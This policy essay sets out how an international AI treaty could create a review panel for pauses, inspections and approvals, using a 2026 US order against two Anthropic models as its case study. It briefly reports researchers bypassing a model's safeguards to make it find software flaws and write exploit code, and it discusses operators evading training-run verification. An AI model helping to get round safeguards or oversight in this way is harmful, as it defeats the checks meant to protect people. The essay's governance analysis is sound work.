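No existing court or panel was designed to review an order to pause a training run or to admit inspectors within a day. An AI treaty that offered serious review would have to create a new body, and its drafters would need to decide who may use it, what it may examine, how fast it must work and what it can change. A June 2026 dispute in the United States is a useful test of each choice, because the US government stopped two AI models without warning and they came back 19 days later.

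### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic, the American AI company, released two Claude models on 9 June: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order.

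The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same code, including older and weaker ones. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but an outsider with access to the models could have checked it within days.

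The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

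### Who may complain, and about what

The simplest rule would let only member states complain. Governments would filter out weak cases, and the authority would face opponents it already knows. But a government may prefer to stay silent, and so may a company that will soon need the regulator's approval again. After a US government order led to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic worked with the government on new safeguards, while one of its customers, the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech, went to court. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the firm had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on it. The firm sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted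 the order a week later.

Customers can therefore bring a challenge that the developer will not. But no panel could hear them all, since Anthropic put the users of its withdrawn model in the hundreds of millions. A workable rule would give full standing to member states, the holder of an approval, the owner of an inspected site and anyone the authority names on a list. People who depend on a service, such as the clinic in the invented case, would get a narrower right. They could ask for the service back, or for compensation, but could not challenge the authority's judgment of the danger.

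Member states should also be able to challenge an approval. A reviewer that heard only complaints about restrictions would push the authority only towards permitting more. Under the November agreement, the United States and China can each withhold permission for a run, but without a right to challenge approvals, every other government would have to accept a run it considered reckless.

A rule that only listed formal decisions can be reviewed would be easy to apply but also easy to avoid. The June order formally restricted only foreigners, but in effect it shut the models down for Americans too. Officials can also apply pressure without issuing an order. The administration soon pressed OpenAI, another American developer, to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS. A company that gives in to such pressure has no decision to challenge. A treaty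 could let the company demand a written ruling within 24 hours, and could provide that the officials' request has no force if no ruling arrives.

Under the text by Scher and colleagues, a government that discovers an unlawful training run on its territory must halt it, and the run may resume only with the authority's approval. The authority's refusal to let a run resume should therefore be open to review, even though the national government ordered the halt. The text also lets the director-general make 30-day emergency changes to the training limits. These changes are general rules, which a reviewer would normally leave alone, but an operator should still be able to contest the application of a new limit to a run already under way.

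### Legality only, or the technical merits too

A reviewer limited to legality asks whether the authority had the power to act and followed the right procedure. The June order raised a question of this kind. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, but applied its order to all foreign nationals. American rules also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export only if it releases the technology itself. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its parameters. The government might reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. Judges could settle this argument quickly, using documents that don't need to be secret.

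They would not have addressed Anthropic's factual defence that weaker models could do the same thing. The company in the invented case would have the same problem, because its main defence is also factual.

A second dispute between Anthropic and the government shows how much the standard of review matters. Early in 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under different statutes. In September the appeals court in Washington rejected its case, reasoning that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary of War's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court in California examined the government's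 file of reasons, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls "slim".

Full review of the merits has a serious drawback, because some of the authority's decisions are judgements about how much risk to accept. Three judges have no better claim to make those than the authority does. The treaty could divide the work according to the type of question:

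| Question | Example | How closely the reviewer looks |
|---|---|---|
| What does the treaty mean? | May the authority pause a run on suspicion? | Decides for itself |
| What happened? | Did the company start from an older model? | Decides for itself, with technical help |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Is a one in ten chance of a breach enough for a pause? | Asks only whether the authority considered the evidence and whether a milder step would have worked |

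The last check needs a list of milder steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers one for cases where the evidence is ambiguous. The inspecting side could ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, then use more intrusive methods than it normally may. The paper reserves a precautionary shutdown for extreme cases because of its economic cost. A reviewer could ask the authority why it had skipped the earlier steps. In the invented case, the authority might have a good answer, since the run would end before a slow inquiry could finish.

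### Judges and technical assessors

Ordinary judges could rely on experts called by each side. This is cheap and familiar, but judges with no training in the subject would have to choose between experts who disagree. Alternatively, technical specialists could sit as judges and vote, as engineers and scientists do in many cases at Europe's Unified Patent Court. A compromise is to have experts sit with the judges without voting. The law of the sea convention says a court may appoint at least two scientific experts in this role.

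It would make sense for specialists to vote on questions of fact, where a judge who cannot read a training log contributes little, but less sense for them to vote on what the treaty means. A panel might have three judges and two specialist assessors, with all five voting on the facts and only the judges voting on the law.

Qualified assessors would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also quote the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. Most people with the right experience have worked for a company that might appear before the panel, or for one of its rivals. The treaty could require assessors to wait two years after such work before joining the panel, and pay them well enough that they would accept the wait. It should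 also exempt them from the authority's monitoring of researchers while they serve, because otherwise the authority would be tracking the people who review its decisions.

To check whether a training run produces the model the developer declared, assessors could rerun part of it on a small set of computers that both sides trust, as Baker and colleagues describe. Reproducing the model exactly is difficult because graphics chips add numbers in a varying order and the rounding errors build up. Developers can reduce this problem by recording their random settings and using arithmetic that always rounds the same way. Baker and colleagues also warn that many verification technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to cheat them. The parties to a treaty should fund research on these technologies before they promise anyone a technical review.

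### Secret evidence

The authority's suspicion about the second data centre may come from a member state's spies, who will not want the company to know how they found out. The panel may release a dangerous run if it ignores their evidence, but if it relies on evidence the company has never seen, the company cannot answer it.

Since 1997, Britain has used special advocates as a compromise, mainly in deportation and terrorism cases. A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who attends the closed part of the hearing and argues for the excluded person. The advocate can challenge the evidence but normally may not talk to that person after reading it. This restriction matters a great deal in a technical case, because an advocate who reads that the second data centre drew unusual power on 3 May normally cannot ask the company what was running there that day.

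In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights added a minimum requirement that detained terrorism suspects receive enough detail about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. The company in the invented case would have to receive at least the dates, the site and the type of activity. The source and the method of collection could stay secret.

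Evidence that a supplier will not show even to judges is a harder problem. In June 2008 the International Criminal Court halted its first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because the prosecutor had promised to keep confidential more than 200 documents that might have helped the defence. Many of them came from the UN. The judges lifted the halt in November, after the suppliers had agreed to let them read the material. An AI authority should avoid such promises. The treaty could let it use any tip to decide where to look, but forbid it from defending a ruling with evidence that the panel may not read.

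Security clearance is another obstacle, because the United States will not clear a Chinese lawyer to read American intelligence. Each government could keep a list of foreign advocates it trusts, and the company could choose from the list kept by the government that supplied the intelligence. The company might doubt the loyalty of an advocate cleared by its accuser, but choosing from ten names is better than having no advocate.

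The company also has secrets, and the November agreement would give it reason to withhold them, because the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French developer that submitted its training code to a review office inside that body would be giving it to two foreign governments. The panel therefore has to sit outside the technical body and have its own confidentiality rule.

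### Deadlines

The largest training run the AI drafts allow is 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second, though in practice a training run might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a thousand chips would perform about 4×10¹⁷ operations a second and finish the largest allowed run in about 29 days. The run in the invented case is half as large and would take about 15 days, or 12 if the chips ran at 50 per cent of their maximum speed.

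| Decision | Time | Number of 29-day runs that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The International Court of Justice's urgent order in the LaGrand case | About 1 day | 0.03 |
| A judge's ruling on entry under the Euratom Treaty | 3 days at most | 0.1 |
| The June order, from the letter to restored access | 19 days | 0.65 |
| Refusal to suspend Anthropic's supply-chain designation | 28 days | 0.96 |
| The seabed chamber's order for Nauru's contractor | 43 days | 1.5 |
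| Judgment on Anthropic's designation in Washington | 200 days | 7 |
| The advisory opinion on the right to strike | 30 months | 31 |

The Washington court made both decisions quickly by legal standards. Anthropic had asked for urgent help, and the judges sped up the case. But the court took about as long to answer the urgent request as the largest lawful training run would take, and seven times as long to reach a final judgment. A panel reviewing decisions about training runs has to rule within days, and only a permanent body with judges on call could do that.

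More chips leave even less time for review. Ten thousand H100s would finish the largest run in about three days, and 100,000 would finish it in seven hours. No panel could hear a case during a seven-hour run. For developers with that many chips, useful review has to happen before training starts, when the authority refuses permission or attaches conditions. An approval could also limit the number of chips so that every run above a certain size lasts at least two weeks, leaving time to deal with a problem.

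A deadline for the judges also needs a consequence. If a pause ended automatically whenever they missed it, a backlog at the registry could lead to the release of a dangerous model. If nothing happened, the authority could win by supplying its evidence slowly. It would be safer to make the authority automatically pay the company's costs from the first day after the deadline for as long as the machines stayed off. The UN Ombudsperson's 60-day rule also attaches a consequence to inaction, but that consequence, removal from a list, can be reversed.

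### When a challenge should suspend the decision

Suspensive effect would let the company continue training until the panel ruled. It is worth granting if the expected harm of a wrongful halt is greater than that of a wrongful release. The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the company is innocent, and its idle chips cost it 48,000 dollars a day. A 30-day review then has an expected cost of 0.9 × 30 × 48,000, or about 1.3 million dollars. Suppose also that one rule-breaking run in 10,000 would lead to a disaster if the panel let it continue. Since there is a 10 per cent chance that this run breaks the rules, the expected harm of letting it continue is the size of the disaster divided by 100,000.

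| Size of the disaster | Expected harm of release | If the review takes 30 days (a halt costs 1.3 million dollars) | If it takes 3 days (a halt costs 130,000 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion dollars | 10,000 dollars | Let the run continue | Let the run continue |
| 100 billion dollars | 1 million dollars | Let the run continue | Keep the pause |
| 1 trillion dollars | 10 million dollars | Keep the pause | Keep the pause |

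With a 30-day review, keeping the halt in force until the review ends is justified if the disaster it might prevent would cause at least about 130 billion dollars in damage. With a three-day review, the threshold falls to 13 billion, because a shorter halt costs the company less. Fast review can therefore partly replace suspensive effect. This assumes that most of the danger arises as soon as the machines restart, since an operator could copy the model out of the building within minutes. If the danger instead grew steadily with each day of training, a shorter review would reduce the company's loss and the expected harm in the same proportion, and the threshold would stay the same.

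The harm at issue in the MIRI texts is human extinction. If one values eight billion lives at a million dollars each, a 30-day pause should stay in force unless a rule-breaking run has less than about a one in 600 million chance of causing extinction. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so judges could not apply the formula case by case. Another drawback is that the largest developers would find it easiest to get their pauses suspended, because a developer with ten times as many chips loses ten times as much each day. A loss that large would change the 30-day answer in the last row to a release.

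The treaty should therefore specify in advance which types of decision stay in force during a challenge, as the aviation treaty does. Pauses and inspection orders would stay in force, while sanctions and orders to surrender chips would be suspended until the challenge was decided. The panel could make exceptions, for instance where a pause would cause a loss that money could not compensate for.

Courts already lean this way when security is at stake. The Washington judges who refused to suspend the supply-chain designation contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military supply during a war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

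### What the panel could order

The panel should be able to modify a decision as well as cancel or confirm it, because the authority may be only partly right. The June dispute ended with a partial solution in which some users got access first and the rest got it once the developer had added a safeguard. Similarly, a panel should be able to let a run continue with an inspector at the controls, or limit an inspection to two halls of a building. It should also be able to order the authority to destroy information it had no right to collect.

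Compensation matters more if pauses stay in force during a challenge, because some companies that did nothing wrong will then lose money. The authority could pay them from a fund to which developers contribute a small fee with each application. Member states would also learn from repeated payments that the authority was pausing runs on weak evidence. But the prospect of paying compensation could make officials too reluctant to order pauses. To limit that risk, the money should come from the fund rather than the budget of the office that ordered the pause, and the panel should award only the actual cost of idle machines, not expected profit.

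### The case against strong review

One argument against a powerful review panel is that a company with good lawyers might file objection after objection until the authority gave up. This tactic works where a challenge suspends the decision. If the machines stay off until the panel rules, a guilty company can't keep using them by prolonging the case. Repeated objections could still exhaust the authority's staff, so the panel should hear all the complaints about one order together and allow only one round of written argument.

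Leaks are harder to prevent. A spy could recruit any judge, assessor or advocate who sees a company's code or a government's intelligence. To reduce this risk, assessors can work inside the data centre and take nothing away. Baker and colleagues also suggest tests that give only a yes or no answer, so that the people who run them learn almost nothing else. Neither precaution protects intelligence reports, which somebody has to read. A government with a very sensitive source might therefore decide not to share its suspicion, and the authority would then miss some violations. The designer has to accept this or give up on testing secret evidence.

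Technical staff may also object to lawyers overruling them. Leaving judgements about acceptable risk to the authority answers much of this objection. Review is still useful because officials can act on thin technical evidence, as the June order showed. By Anthropic's account, the government at first described its evidence only orally, and that evidence concerned a technique that produced nothing weaker models could not also produce.

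The most serious objection to a review panel is that it could release a dangerous run, and no appeal could undo the result, whereas a wrongly paused run is only delayed. This is a good reason to make wrongful releases less likely than wrongful pauses. The treaty could let a simple majority award compensation but require four of the five panel members to agree that the facts support a restart. It is a weaker reason for having no review, because an authority that never has to defend its reasoning can also allow a dangerous run. It might clear a run that its own inspectors doubted, and only a challenge to the approval would reveal that.

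#### China and independent regulators

*A Narrow Path*, the plan that begins with a 20-year moratorium, relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of politics. That assumption does not fit China, where regulators and courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The sudden halt to the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, in 2020 showed how quickly Chinese regulators can act once political conditions change. Local officials also have their own incentives, and during the campaign against smog in the 2010s, some under-reported pollution to protect their industries until the central government sent its own inspectors. A treaty that let national bodies review pauses would give a developer in Shanghai much less protection than one in Paris, and other states would have little reason to trust a Chinese body that cleared a Chinese training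 run.

An international panel avoids part of the problem, since China would not have to create an independent regulator at home. But China would have to accept judges it did not control, and its record on that is mixed. It takes part in trade disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), as both complainant and defendant, but it refused to take part in the Philippines' arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award. China's civil nuclear industry may be a better guide. Its regulators belong to a Party-led government, yet they work with international inspectors, and outsiders rely on the regulators' competence and on measurements they can check.

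The panel could likewise rely as little as possible on anyone's independence. The United States and China could each name one judge, with a third from neither country. Each country could keep a sealed copy of the test results and repeat the tests. The United States might need this reassurance as much as China, because the June order shows that a few American officials can also impose controls with little outside scrutiny.

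### How governments disable review bodies

A panel that works well will eventually annoy a powerful government. Two examples show what can happen next.

A state that loses a trade case at the WTO can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. Appointments require consensus, so one government can block them all. The United States argued that the body exceeded its powers, missed its 90-day deadline and treated its earlier rulings as binding. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 the body had fewer than three members. According to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, the blockade has lasted six years.

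The first stage, a ruling by a panel, still works. In November 2026 WTO members considered Brazil's request for a panel on American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). But a panel's report isn't binding while an appeal is pending, and appeals stay pending because the appeal body has no members. Indonesia filed such an appeal in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The EU, China and others have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but this helps only when both sides of a dispute have joined the agreement.

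The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional organisation, lasted a much shorter time. Individuals could sue their governments there. In November 2008 it ruled for Mike Campbell and other white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had taken, finding that the government had discriminated by race and denied them compensation and access to courts. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling and argued that the tribunal had no legal basis. The tribunal reported this to the region's leaders, who could have acted against Zimbabwe but instead ordered a review of the tribunal in August 2010 and did not renew the terms of judges whose terms were about to expire. In 2011 they stopped it hearing cases, and in 2014 they adopted a new protocol that would admit only disputes between states. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the country's president had acted unlawfully by taking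 part, but that did not bring the tribunal back.

An AI panel would be vulnerable to the same methods, and to others that the November agreement makes easier. Under the agreement, the director-general may create and disband technical divisions, so if the review office were a division, the official it reviews could disband it. The members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, provide the budget. The Council can also amend the agreement on its own.

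| Method | Safeguard in the treaty |
|---|---|
| Blocking appointments | Judges stay until their successors arrive. After 60 days of deadlock, the registry draws lots among candidates the states have already nominated |
| Appealing to a body that cannot sit | The first ruling becomes final if no appeal panel meets within 14 days |
| Withholding money | The panel receives a fixed share of the authority's budget, two years in advance |
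| Abolishing the panel by internal order | The treaty creates the panel and gives the director-general no power over it |
| Changing its powers after an unwelcome ruling | Amendments need two thirds of all member states, take effect after two years and never apply to cases already filed |
| Ignoring its rulings | Member states must not enforce an order that the panel has cancelled |

As a last safeguard, if the panel cancelled a pause, the host state could lawfully let the machines restart without waiting for the authority to agree. This would work because the authority depends on governments to carry out its orders.

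No treaty wording would have saved the Southern African tribunal, because the member governments agreed to end it. The safeguards work better against a single government that wants to disable a panel while staying in the treaty, as the United States has done at the WTO. Such a government could still withdraw, but it would have to do so publicly and give up the benefits of membership.

### A model procedure for the invented case

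Suppose the authority issues the pause and the 24-hour inspection order at the same time, when the company is halfway through training its model. The panel always has a duty judge available, and the treaty sets the following timetable.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The authority delivers both decisions with its reasons and a summary of any secret evidence. The company stops the run and saves the model. Both data centres must preserve their records, and the host state sends officials to the second one |
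| 4 | The company files its objection, and the host state may add its own. The registry assigns two assessors and offers the company a list of cleared advocates |
| 8 | The judge receives the authority's full file. The advocate, who has already spoken to the company, reads the secret part |
| 12 | The judge hears both sides by video about the inspection |
| 16 | The judge confirms, narrows or cancels the inspection order |
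| 20 | The assessors start rerunning samples of the training |
| 24 | Inspectors enter the second data centre, leave the clinic's machines running and seal everything they copy |
| 60 | The assessors report on the training samples and on the second data centre's power and network records |
| 66 | The company, the authority and the advocate comment on the report |
| 72 | The full panel of three judges and two assessors rules on the pause |

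The rerun fits into this schedule. One per cent of the company's planned run is 5×10²¹ operations, which a hundred H100s under the panel's control would complete in about 35 hours. The assessors would repeat the first steps from the declared starting point and check whether the result matches the company's earliest saved copy. Because a company could train honestly for an hour and then switch to an older model, the assessors would also repeat short stretches chosen at random from the rest of the run.

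If both allegations prove false, the company restarts on the fourth day and finishes about six days later. It can claim 144,000 dollars from the fund for the three lost days. If the samples don't match, the pause continues and the Executive Council considers whether the host state has broken the treaty. The host state can contest a finding of breach over several months, and no sanctions take effect until it has done so.

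Many real cases would probably be less clear-cut. For example, the power records might clear the second data centre, but the rerun might be inconclusive because the company had not recorded all its random settings. The panel could then extend the pause once, to the seventh day, which would bring the cost to 336,000 dollars. After that, it would have to decide on the evidence it had. It should count missing records against the company if the treaty required the company to keep them, and against the authority if its inspectors lost them.

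A guilty operator could still delete files in the first hour, before any official arrived. The panel could treat an unexplained gap in the records as evidence of a breach, though this would sometimes punish an honest company whose disk had failed. Continuous monitoring of declared data centres would reduce this problem, but it would not have covered the second data centre, which was undeclared.

The training leader on the authority's list needs a different timetable. A duty judge could hide her entry from employers and border guards within the same 72 hours, and the panel could take two months to decide whether the entry should stay on the list. The dismissed inspector would challenge the dismissal before a staff tribunal named in the treaty.

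Under the November agreement, if the panel lifted the pause, the United States or China could argue that the restart was a new run and withhold its inspectors' approval. The treaty would also need a clause saying that the panel's ruling counts as approval by both countries' inspectors. The two governments would have to accept this clause before they knew whose company would need it.
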